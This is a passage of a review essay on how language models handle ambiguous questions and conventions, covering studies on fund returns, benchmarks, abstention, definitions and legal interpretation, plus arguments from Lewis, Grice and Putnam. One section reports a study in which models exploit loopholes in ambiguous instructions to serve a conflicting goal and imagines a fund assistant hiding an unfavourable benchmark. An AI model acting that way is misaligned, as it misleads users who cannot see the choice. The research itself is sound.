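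Newer models also tend to answer at once. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA with a simulated user who had one interpretation in mind and corrected any wrong assumption. Only 30.5% of Claude's conversations and 31.8% of GPT-5.4's had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

Those figures don't mean that the models guessed badly, because Dutta and colleagues tested every interpretation of each question, 3,649 interpretations of 1,142 questions. A model that always chose one interpretation could therefore match the user in at most 1,142 ÷ 3,649, or about 31%, of conversations. To do much better, it had to find out what the user meant. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguities, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But it also repeated itself 1.8 times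 on average, and conversations grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

### Five correct returns for one fund

Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, looked for silent readings and flags directly. They used Indian mutual funds because they could calculate the correct answer under each interpretation. Investors can buy a fund's Regular plan through a distributor, who earns a commission, or its Direct plan, which has the same portfolio and lower fees. They can leave their gains in the fund or have them paid out, and can invest once or every month. "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" therefore has at least five correct answers:

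| Investment | Measure | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Regular plan, gains left in | Annualised, 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct plan, gains left in | Annualised, 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular plan, gains paid out | Cash-flow return, 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, one lump sum | Annualised, 5 years | 15.67% |
| Direct plan, 5,000 rupees a month | Cash-flow return, 5 years | 13.66% |

The annualised return compares the value of a single investment on two dates. The cash-flow return also accounts for when the investor paid money in or took it out. On a million rupees, the two plans differ by about 29,300 rupees over three years.

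Some of these differences are due to conventions. No fact about the fund or the investor determines whether "returns" covers the past three years or the past five, or which measure to use. The choice of measure can change which investors appear to have done better. In the Regular plan, investors who took payouts had a higher cash-flow return than the annualised return of those who left their gains in, but they ended up with less money (144.1 rupees for every 100 invested, compared with 147.9).

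Other differences come from facts about the investor. Someone who already owns the fund bought either the Direct or the Regular plan, and paid either all at once or monthly. An assistant with access to the account could look this up and would not have to choose a definition.

Yadav and colleagues scored only material choices, meaning open choices that change the answer by more than a set tolerance. In their first two studies, they tested what models do with vague data and with clearly labelled alternatives. In the third, they left out facts about the investor.

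### One vaguely named figure

The first study tested three older models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B. Each answered the same 14 questions in three wordings, which gave 126 answers for each kind of data. When the models received every candidate figure, clearly labeled, 7 of the 126 answers were wrong. When they received only one figure, which was vaguely named and not the one requested, 96 were wrong.

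In one case, the user asked how much money had flowed into equity funds in a month, after subtracting withdrawals. The data contained only a field called "growth", with the value 84,955. This was the change in the funds' total value, including market movements. GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, 2.9 times the true figure of 29,329. No accepted convention makes this answer correct, so Yadav and colleagues call it a mislabel rather than a silent reading.

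The answer to another question did depend on a convention, namely whether an index's return includes dividends. The user asked whether funds that invest in large companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of fifty large Indian companies. The funds had returned 8.2%. The Nifty 50 had returned 7.6% counting share prices alone (the price index) and 8.9% with dividends reinvested (the total-return index). The data included only the 7.6% figure, and all nine answers concluded that the funds had beaten the index. They had beaten the price index but not the total-return index, which India's regulator has required funds to use as their benchmark since 2018. Three of the nine also called 7.6% the total-return figure, which is false under either convention.

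Labels alone don't explain the contrast between 7 and 96, because the labelled data also contained the right figure and the vague data did not. To separate the two effects, Yadav and colleagues gave three small open models a single wrong figure under an accurate name. Mislabels fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the figure belonged to something clearly different, such as another company, but only from 59 to 57 out of 72 when it measured something closely related, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow. The scoring was also strict, counting an answer that correctly named its measure as wrong if it didn't mention the alternative.

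Newer models did not always do better. On the same test with vague data, GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 answers and pointed out the problem or asked the user in the other 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 99.

### Alternatives in the order of the columns

In the second study, eleven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, answered questions about ten real funds. The models could see or look up labelled figures for both plans. Some questions did not specify which plan the user meant, and others did not specify whether the user had invested once or every month.

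Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the answers and recorded which choices each answer mentioned. They agreed about 713 answers that gave a figure for an open question, and 149 of these (21%) did not mention the open choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.5-122B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick produced 140 of the 149. The two readers' own answers mentioned the open choice in every case they agreed on. Reading their own answers could have biased this result, but an outside model reread their 160 answers to open questions and found none that left out the open choice.

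Models that listed both plans usually started with the one in the table's first column, doing so in 130 of 145 answers. When the researchers swapped the columns, the plan listed first changed in 61 of 84 pairs of answers. Grok 4.7 called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in 8 of the 10 answers that listed it first, and in none that listed it second. The column order seems to have led the model to report a convention that nobody had adopted.

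An answer that lists both figures with labels is accurate whichever comes first. The order would matter if readers acted on the first figure and ignored the second, but Yadav and colleagues did not test this.

### Defaults in place of missing facts

The 81 answers that didn't specify how the user had invested were all based on a single lump sum, even though the user had written "I have been investing" about the period since 2021, which suggests regular payments.

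The third study examined such defaults in agents, models that can use tools to look up information. In one case, a user asked how much money would reach the bank after selling a fund. India withholds tax on this kind of gain if the investor lives abroad, and on a gain of 52,835 rupees this comes to

52,835 × 0.30 × 1.04 ≈ 16,484 rupees

where 30% is the rate and 1.04 adds a 4% levy on the tax. When the researchers removed the investor's residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for residents in 20 runs out of 20 and never mentioned the assumption. Finding the fact did not guarantee using it either. In another set of 15 runs, the model retrieved the user's non-resident status every time, but in 14 of them it repeated a figure that a tool had calculated for residents.

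In the other case, GPT-4.1 calculated a tax bill of 23,516 rupees using a rule that India had replaced in July 2024. The correct bill was 26,145 rupees. The mistake is like saying there are nine planets, which was also right until the relevant body changed the rule. But taxpayers have to follow the current rule, while some astronomers still prefer a definition that includes Pluto.

Yadav and colleagues chose these two models because both had failed in earlier trials, so the results show how such errors happen, not how common they are. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the missing fact without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 of their runs. Yet Gemini 3.8 Flash did very badly with vaguely named figures. Finding a missing fact that is in a file, such as residency, may therefore be a separate ability from flagging an open convention that no file can settle, such as the meaning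 of "return", though the tasks differed too much to be sure.

When a model chooses one reading of a question without saying so, the figure it gives is real, so checking it against the data reveals no error. The researchers' tests of AI judges and of prompts meant to prevent such silent choices had mixed results.

### Underspecified questions in benchmarks

The tests that developers use to compare models may encourage the models to choose one interpretation of a question without saying so. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) used a small language model to find underspecified questions in four popular benchmarks. The model flagged 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, which requires several steps of reasoning. These shares are rough, because the model had matched human labels only 71 to 77%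 of the time.

The question in the paper's title comes from Natural Questions, the benchmark used to make AmbigQA. The official answer is Manchester City, and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The question doesn't give a year, and the name of the competition is ambiguous. "The Championship" is the second tier of English football, where Leicester has played and Manchester City, in recent decades, has not. "Richest" could refer to a club's income, its market value or its owner's wealth, and the choice of measure is a convention.

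Huang and colleagues then had models rewrite the underspecified questions to specify what they had left open, and compared F1 scores before and after. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the official one.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
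| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

Scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons, so many of the original errors were probably correct answers to an unintended reading of the question. But the models that rewrote the questions could see the official answers and may also have made the questions easier, so Huang and colleagues treat the gains as an upper limit.

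They also made little use of AmbigQA's labels, because its annotators used different thresholds for calling a question ambiguous. Some of the questions that Su and Cardie counted as clear may therefore have been ambiguous, and the models may have been right about them.

Scoring by shared words also penalizes flags. F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the official answer with the share of the official words that appear in the answer:

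F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

"Manchester City" scores 100%. "Manchester City by revenue" is more informative but scores only 67% (2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5), because it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/4. Huang and colleagues also found gains with an AI judge, which does not depend on exact words. But both methods compare the response with an official answer, so a model gets no credit for pointing out that the question has several correct answers.

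### How reasoning training affects abstention

Su and Cardie suggest that training has the same effect, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful. They did not test this, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after different kinds of training. It used 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as they stand. Some rest on false premises, some have answers that nobody knows, and others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. A model counted as abstaining if it avoided a definite answer, for instance by expressing doubt, adding a caveat or asking for more detail. This definition is broader than Su and Cardie's and could include a flag.

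Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before answering, often by rewarding correct solutions in mathematics and programming. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics, their speciality, where they sometimes made up information missing from the problem.

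Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. The result for OpenAI's o1 was mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, which resembles the gap that Su and Cardie found. Kirichenko and colleagues think the cause may be a reward that favours confident, definite answers. The Tülu 3 models fit this explanation, since their abstention fell during a final training stage that rewarded only checkable results. Instructions describing when not to answer improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models.

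These models date from 2024 and 2025, and most leading models now receive reasoning training. The best models in Yadav and colleagues' second study named every open choice, so such training does not necessarily make a model pick one interpretation without saying so, at least when the alternatives are easy to see. Few of the AbstentionBench questions concern conventions, so the study is better evidence about how models handle missing information and unknown answers.

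### Do models agree on what is checkable?

A model has to recognize what kind of question it faces before it can decide whether its answer needs a flag. Rhodes (2026) tested a related ability in *Not Self-Decidable*. Companies that use AI agents have to check that the agents follow rules, but a simple program can check only some of those rules. It can check "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" by comparing dates, but "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgement. Rhodes asked four older models, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to sort such rules into the two groups.

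Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On clear cases, the models scored 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the European Union's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, they scored only 0.20 to 0.50. The lowest score was for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o called 41 conditions checkable and Llama called 145 checkable, with 39 in common. They also agreed that 84 needed judgement, so they agreed on 123 of the 231, or 53.2%. Chance alone would give 41.8%, and

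κ = (0.532 − 0.418) ÷ (1 − 0.418) ≈ 0.20

At least one of the four models disagreed with the others on 65% of the conditions from the AI Act, 52% of those from FINRA and 33% of those from a set of rules for a company's credit agent. No model was consistently cautious. In the legal texts, GPT-4o called the fewest conditions checkable, but in the agent rules it called more of them checkable than Llama did.

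Longer instructions with worked examples roughly halved the disagreement on the AI Act, to 34%. But where they produced a new consensus on the legal texts, that consensus matched the reference labels only 58% of the time, compared with 89% for conditions on which the models had agreed from the start. A different set of equally correct examples raised the 58% to 76%. The reference labels came from another language model, so these match rates are uncertain. The disagreement doesn't depend on those labels, and Rhodes found similarly low agreement on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted.

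Rhodes argues against the view that the borderline conditions have no right label, partly because models contradicted themselves. When neutral wording was added, GPT-4o changed its label on 44% of the disputed conditions but only 7% of the clear ones. But the models had to choose one of two labels without hedging, so they could not report that a condition was borderline. A holist like Quine would expect trouble in such cases anyway. The models agree on clear cases, like the speakers Grice and Strawson described, but this agreement does not settle how to label the unclear ones.

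A checkable claim can also depend on a convention. A program can check how long a company keeps its logs only after someone has defined "log". Rhodes's results therefore suggest that models would have difficulty telling conventions from evidence in borderline cases, but Rhodes didn't test this.

### Definitions, units and scientific classifications

There seems to be no published test of whether models flag the convention behind an answer about a contested scientific classification or a unit. Several studies test closely related behavior.

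Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested questions whose answers depend on a definition. In one contract, for example, "Trademarks" meant only the names in an attached list, so a distributor did not have to report misuse of a similar name. They also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a group of restaurants. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. Unlike an invented word, a familiar word gives no sign that its definition is missing.

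The models could usually apply a definition once they had it. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra followed a stated redefinition 99.8% of the time. Without a definition, however, a model's confidence did little to show when it was wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of the invented-vocabulary questions incorrectly, and on 93 of them it gave the same wrong answer in ten further attempts. Asking a model whether it is sure is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has overlooked another definition. But the questions were multiple choice, so the models could not flag that another definition was possible.

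*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) measured which units models use when a question doesn't specify any. The models gave sums of money in US dollars 80% of the time on average, and in local currency 17% of the time. They gave distances in Germany, Japan, Russia and China only in metric units, but used imperial units for 73% of distances between American cities. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested whether models adapt to the user's country, including mixed cases such as Britain, where people use miles per hour for speed but Celsius for temperature. The models could work out the context but failed to use it in their answers.

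An answer in a unit the reader doesn't use is inconvenient but rarely misleading, because an answer such as "300 miles" shows which convention applies. Models are more likely to mislead with units whose names have several meanings, such as the gallon, the cup and the gigabyte. Neither study concentrated on these units.

The closest evidence from biological classification is *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark for models that identify organisms in pictures. Its classification divides the traditional class Reptilia into four classes. The answer "Reptilia" for a snake matches many textbooks, but strict scoring counts it as an error. Lenient scoring raised results for reptiles by 10 percentage points and results for classes in general by 8. It made almost no difference from the level of family downwards, where biologists had changed few of the names. Strict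 scoring therefore partly measures whether a model follows the benchmark's convention rather than how well it identifies organisms.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), a paper about a different subject, includes only a few sample answers about Pluto. One states flatly that Pluto is not a planet. Others name the International Astronomical Union and its definition, and add that many people still consider Pluto a planet. One of these identifies the right convention but wrongly states that Pluto's gravity is too weak to make it round.

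## The case for stating the convention in the answer

Language models often pick one reading of a question without saying so, even when they can tell that it has several. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle the matter. They exclude words like "bank", where the context usually makes one sense correct. Most of their examples are contested words such as "hate speech" and "qualified", but the definition also covers a model that picks one meaning of "planet" or "unemployed" without saying so.

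The simplest argument for stating the convention is that it takes only a few words and shows readers what would change the answer. Suppose someone reads only that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and then hears a figure of 7.5%. They may think that one source is wrong or out of date. If the first source had said "4.0% on the official measure, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work", they would suspect that the two sources counted different people.

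### What a silent choice can damage

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe harms to the user's reasoning, to the answer and to the vocabulary that people share.

In their example of harm to reasoning, applicants to American law schools read about the schools and visited them before rankings became dominant, and in doing so worked out what they wanted from a legal education. A ranking let them skip this. Suppose an applicant asks a chatbot for the best law school, and it names the one whose graduates earn the most. Including the words "by graduates' salaries" in the answer gives her a reason to ask herself whether she cares about salaries, a question she may never consider if she is given only a name.

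A model can mislead a manager who asks which applicant is the most qualified. Suppose Ana scores 9 out of 10 for sales and 5 for teamwork, while Ben scores 6 and 9. Ana wins 7.8 to 6.9 if sales counts for 70% of the total, but Ben wins 7.5 to 7.0 if the two skills count equally. The answer "Ana" therefore depends on how much teamwork counts, and if the model doesn't state the weights, the manager may think she is deferring to an objective assessment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "normative smuggling", because the model's criteria replace the user's and the result looks neutral.

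When people reuse a model's answers, they can end up using the same word for different things without knowing it. Suppose researchers have a model label 10,000 online posts as toxic or not. If 400 posts contain threats or slurs and another 800 are only rude, the toxic share is 4% on a narrow definition and 12% on a broad one. Other researchers may later treat the labels as facts about the posts and compare them with another website's labels, made under the other definition. They could then report that one website is three times as toxic as the other when only the definitions differ.

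These are plausible mechanisms more than measured effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and hope that others will measure the harms.

### Why a model's silence differs from a person's

People often choose one meaning of a word without saying so. A teacher in Chicago who says there are seven continents rarely adds that schools in Mexico teach six. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more when models do this, and two of them concern scale and trust. Because a model is cheap and always available, any habit of choosing one reading affects everyone who consults it. People are also perhaps more likely to treat a model's confident prose as final, and a human answer as a starting point for their own thinking.

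The remaining reason is that users usually have no way to appeal a model's choice. Institutions tend to settle meanings through recognized procedures, in which identifiable people give reasons for their decisions. Astronomers who dislike the 2006 definition of "planet" know who adopted it, what the vote was, and where to propose a change. A user who reads only that Pluto is not a planet doesn't learn that anybody decided this.

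A flag helps most with this last problem. A model that names the International Astronomical Union directs the reader to a decision that people can look up and dispute. A flag does less about scale, because a model used by millions will still influence which definition they hear first. The point about how people receive answers is the least certain, since users can ask a follow-up question, though they need some reason to do so.

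### Is a trampoline "landscaping"?

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's back garden. A girl later fell and hit her face on the wooden board around it, and her father sued. Snell's insurance policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping" but did not define the word, and the insurer refused to defend him. The trial court ruled that the everyday meaning of the word did not include installing a trampoline, according to the appeals court's opinion in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024).

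Kevin Newsom, another judge on the appeal, consulted several dictionaries, and Snell's lawyers supplied more definitions. They lead to different results:

| Definition of landscaping | Source | Does Snell's project count? |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the plant cover of a natural landscape | Merriam-Webster | Not the trampoline |
| Improving an area's appearance by changing its contours, adding ornaments or planting | Oxford | Arguably, since he dug a pit and added a decorative wooden edge |
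| Any activity that modifies the visible features of an area | Wikipedia | Yes |

The judges had photographs of the finished trampoline, but they could not show which definition of landscaping to use. Newsom (2024) recounts in a separate opinion that he then had a clerk ask ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. Its answer was yes, with a broad definition that covered changes made for looks or practical use.

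Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that a judge would ordinarily compare the competing definitions, weigh the policy considerations and publish reasons that others can criticize or appeal. The model's "yes" left out the competing definitions on which the case depended. They add that a more accurate model would not fix this, because the question is framed as if it had one correct answer.

ChatGPT's answer included a definition but gave no sign that anyone defined the word differently, so a reader could easily have mistaken the definition for a fact about English. Newsom got a better answer to the same question from Google's Bard, which replied that it depended on the definition and gave a broad one that included the trampoline and a narrow one that didn't. But Bard went too far in adding that there was no right or wrong answer. "Yes" is wrong under its narrow definition, and courts have rules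 for choosing between the meanings of an unclear contract.

Newsom later thought it might have been a mistake to ask the models about the trampoline directly. He concluded that they were better at describing how people use a word than at applying it to a particular case, and he advised judges to try several wordings and report the results. He also noticed that ChatGPT left out a regional convention when asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan". It described only a sled, though in parts of the American South and Midland the word can also mean a knitted cap.

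The court ruled against Snell without settling what "landscaping" means, because he had stated on his insurance application that he did not build recreational equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

Answers that don't state their definition would be less worrying if a model used the same definition each time. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 older models about 138 insurance disputes, wording the question nine ways for each dispute. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of model and dispute, the model answered "covered" to some wordings and "not covered" to others. Some wordings were confusing, such as asking whether the model disagreed that a person was not covered, so many of the reversals probably reflect trouble with negation rather than a change of definition. GPT-4 was also more consistent than the total suggests, since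 at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125 of the 138 disputes. Still, a lawyer who wants a particular answer could keep rewording the question until the model gives it. If each answer included its definition, a judge could see whether the definition had changed with the wording.

### Where the 85% figure comes from

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that 85% of scenarios produced disagreement about what counts as "humanity's benefit", a figure from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In that paper, He, Nadeem and colleagues took 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. One rule was that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". For this rule, at least one of the five models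 disagreed with the others in more than 85% of the scenarios.

This is a demanding standard of agreement, since a split of four to one counts the same as a split of three to two. If each model independently found a violation one time in five, the five would fail to agree in

1 − (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 67%

of scenarios. A single unusually strict model could also cause most of the disagreement. And the rule was among the most disputed of the 56, of which 20 produced disagreement in more than half of the scenarios.

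The models may also have agreed about what benefits humanity. A response that corrects someone's spelling shows no particular desire to benefit or harm humanity. One model may count it as complying because it breaks no rule, while another may count it as failing because it doesn't express a desire to benefit humanity. As He and colleagues point out, methods of this kind do not check whether a rule applies to the situation.

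The two groups interpret the figure differently. He et al. treat the disagreement as inconsistency and try to reduce it, for example by telling all five models to read a rule narrowly. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no such instruction. Gur-Arieh et al. think the disagreement reflects several defensible moral positions, and say that full agreement might be even more troubling because it would create a false consensus. But if both agreement and disagreement can be signs of a problem, the rate of disagreement can't show whether there is one. We also need separate evidence that a term has several legitimate meanings. That evidence is often easier to find for scientific conventions than for moral rules, because we can point to the schools, statistical offices or biologists who use another definition.

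### Categories that carry value judgments

The word "benefit" obviously involves values, but scientific categories can involve them less visibly. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, describes a concern that unless scientists are vigilant, social values may enter their reasoning and their representations of nature. *Making Intelligence* (2022) explains that the traditional ideal of value-free science allows values that help scientists find the truth but excludes ethical, social and political ones. The philosopher Heather Douglas rejects this ideal for research that informs public policy, where she calls value-free science "unacceptable science".

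One argument against the ideal is that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that chatbots used in science should be able to state such value judgments when needed.

The argument concerns accepting hypotheses, but it extends to measures and categories. Suppose two programs look for tumours in scans. Precision is the share of the scans a program flags that really show a tumour, and recall is the share of all tumours that it finds. A common score combines them:

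F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to finding every tumour, and a β below 1 gives more weight to avoiding false alarms.

| Program | Precision | Recall | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 82% | 72% | 64% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 64% | 72% | 82% |

Changing β can make program A score higher than, lower than or the same as program B, even though the programs themselves stay the same. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that technical choices in building machine-learning systems are value-laden because they promote features people consider desirable. A patient who fears a missed tumour more than an unnecessary biopsy has reason to prefer B. If a model's answer includes only the fact that A scored higher, she cannot know that the result depended on someone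 else's view of the two errors.

Whether the unemployment rate should count people who want full-time work but have only part-time work depends partly on whether one wants to measure joblessness or hardship. Readers can disagree with that choice only if they know that someone made it. This argument doesn't apply to every convention, since nobody's values are at stake when a model gives a distance in kilometres. Where it does apply, the answer should say "not counting people who have stopped looking" rather than just "U-3", because most readers won't know what U-3 leaves out and so won't see what they might object to.

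### When the reading serves another aim

So far the model has had no incentive to favour one reading over another. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models one in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. In one test, they told a model to keep as many of its gold rings, pencils or other objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even though it always predicted in a separate multiple-choice test that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the other models gave more than one.

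Another test used a card game with an ambiguous rule. A player earned 10 points if the card was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. A black, heart-shaped card with an H on it earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped. In a sample response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first read the rule as giving 10 points, then noticed the other reading and claimed 90.

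Choi and colleagues also swapped the points. A model that always read the rule the same way would gain in one version and lose in the other, so its average would be halfway between the two scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged more than that, so it sometimes chose its reading according to the reward, but its average was still far below the maximum. A version about taxes is harder to interpret, because many models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less.

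The researchers supplied the conflicting goal, so the study doesn't show that models develop such goals by themselves. The models are also old now. However, companies routinely give their chatbots instructions that users do not see. A fund company could tell its assistant to present its funds favourably. In the Indian data described earlier, large-company funds beat an index without dividends but not the same index with dividends. The assistant could say that the funds had beaten the index, and a customer would have no way to notice the choice of index, whereas a user who asks for some rings can see that only one arrived.

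Having to name the index would not stop an assistant from choosing the favourable one, and an assistant with a conflicting goal has a reason to leave the name out. But if customers and regulators expect every comparison to name its index, they can notice when the name is missing.

### The objection that all speech selects meanings

Every statement relies on choices that the speaker leaves unstated, and a model that tried to flag them all would never finish its answer. For example, "Pluto is not a planet under the 2006 definition" doesn't specify how round a planet must be or what it means to clear an orbit. A further sentence could explain those terms, but its own words would also rely on unstated choices.

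Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose a single interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice leads to one of the harms they describe. This answers the objection, but it means that an unstated convention is not enough to justify a flag. One also has to explain how leaving the convention out could hurt someone, which is easy for an insurance claim, a job application or a medical test, but much harder for the distance to the next town.

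A prompt often doesn't show how the reader will use the answer. A child in Chicago can copy "seven continents" into her homework and get full marks, but a child in Mexico City may get the question wrong with the same answer. If the prompt doesn't show where the child lives, the model can answer "seven, or six if you count the Americas as one", which works for both.

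## The case for answering by the standard convention

When a pupil in Chicago asks how many continents there are and the teacher answers "seven", she uses the word "continent" as everyone else in the classroom does. One can argue that her answer is complete because the pupil already expected her to count this way, though one could object that it leaves out the other ways of counting. On the first view, a language model that answers "Pluto is not a planet" has also given a complete and honest answer.

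### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), gave the account of conventions that best supports this view. Quine had asked how the meanings of words could be conventional, since people could not have agreed on the meanings of their first words without already having a language. Lewis replied that people can follow a convention without ever agreeing to it, as long as each has a reason to do what the others expect. For example, if a telephone call is cut off, the two callers will be reconnected only if one calls back and the other waits, and neither cares much who does which. Lewis called situations like this coordination problems.

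Using a word is a coordination problem too. In the table below, a writer and a reader can each use "billion" in either of its two senses. Each cell gives the writer's benefit first and the reader's second.

| | Reader understands a thousand million | Reader understands a million million |
|---|---|---|
| Writer means a thousand million | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Writer means a million million | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

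Two people who use the word "billion" do equally well whether it means a thousand million or a million million, provided they both use the same sense. Once each expects the other to mean a thousand million, neither can gain by switching alone, and their continued use of that sense confirms the expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the full definition. Roughly, a regularity is a convention in a population if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and wants everyone to follow it as long as nearly everyone does, but would have wanted the same for some alternative if nearly everyone had followed that instead. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

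When these conditions hold, a flag adds nothing. An American newspaper that printed "a billion, meaning a thousand million" would tell its readers what they already assumed. A writer who used the other sense without saying so would mislead them. Lewis also thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who depart from them disappoint others' reasonable expectations. A defender of plain answers can therefore argue that only departures from the standard usage need a flag. On this view, an astronomer who counts Pluto as a planet should say so, because the official definition excludes it.

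This argument depends on the shared expectation, which readers from different communities may not have, so "the standard convention" needs to specify whose standard it is. "3/4/2027" means 4 March to most Americans and 3 April to most Britons. The format works well within either country, but a chatbot with users in both cannot rely on it unless it has the user's location.

Models often answer as if they shared the user's assumptions when they don't. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) included questions that left out what they were about. Models attempted an answer 471 times, and only 27 of these answers (5.7%) stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that context was missing. Of the answers to such questions, 52.0% were wrong. These questions lacked a fact rather than a definition, so the error rate could be quite different for questions that depend on a convention.

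Lewis also showed that the confidence people need depends on what a mismatch would cost. In the table above, the writer should choose the first sense if she is more than 50% sure that the reader will too. In another of his examples, a person who chooses the first option gains 3 if the other person does the same but loses 26 if not. The second option brings 0 or 1 in the same two cases. If p is the probability that the other person chooses the first option, choosing it is better only when

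3p − 26(1 − p) > 1 − p, which gives p > 0.9

Someone who was 80% sure should therefore choose the second option. Similarly, a model that gives the date of an operation needs to be much surer of the user's date format than one that answers a quiz question. It can avoid the problem by writing "3 April", which is hardly any longer.

People can also follow a convention without knowing that there is an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. Burge argued that these people still follow conventions when they speak. Similarly, children who have only ever heard of seven continents understand one another without being told that the number is a convention, but they may think a foreign visitor who says "six" is wrong.

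### Grice on saying too much, and Putnam on experts

Paul Grice, who had defended the idea of analytic truth against Quine, also studied what people expect of one another in conversation. He proposed that speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. He was less certain about the second half of this rule, since extra information might only waste time. But he noticed that it can also mislead, because listeners assume the speaker had a reason for including it. If a colleague reports that the treasurer was sober at today's meeting, most people would conclude that the treasurer is often drunk, even if the report is true. Similarly, someone who reads that a kilometre is 1,000 metres "under the present definition" may wonder whether a change is coming.

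But the first half of Grice's rule supports some flags. For example, "The fund beat the index" gives an investor too little information if it doesn't specify whether the index includes dividends. Grice's rule is a reason to omit needless flags, but it can't show that a particular flag is needless.

Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Most people who talk about planets have never read the official definition and are content to leave the details to astronomers. If they defer in this way, "Pluto is not a planet" correctly applies the word as they intend it.

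But people defer to experts for different reasons. A jeweller who tests a ring can discover that it is not gold, even if everyone has always called it gold. The astronomers who voted in 2006 already knew the relevant facts about Pluto and chose how to define "planet". Following both can be sensible, but only the jeweller's verdict is evidence about the object. Deference also gives no single answer when experts disagree, as biologists do about how to count bird species.

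### Long answers and ignored warnings

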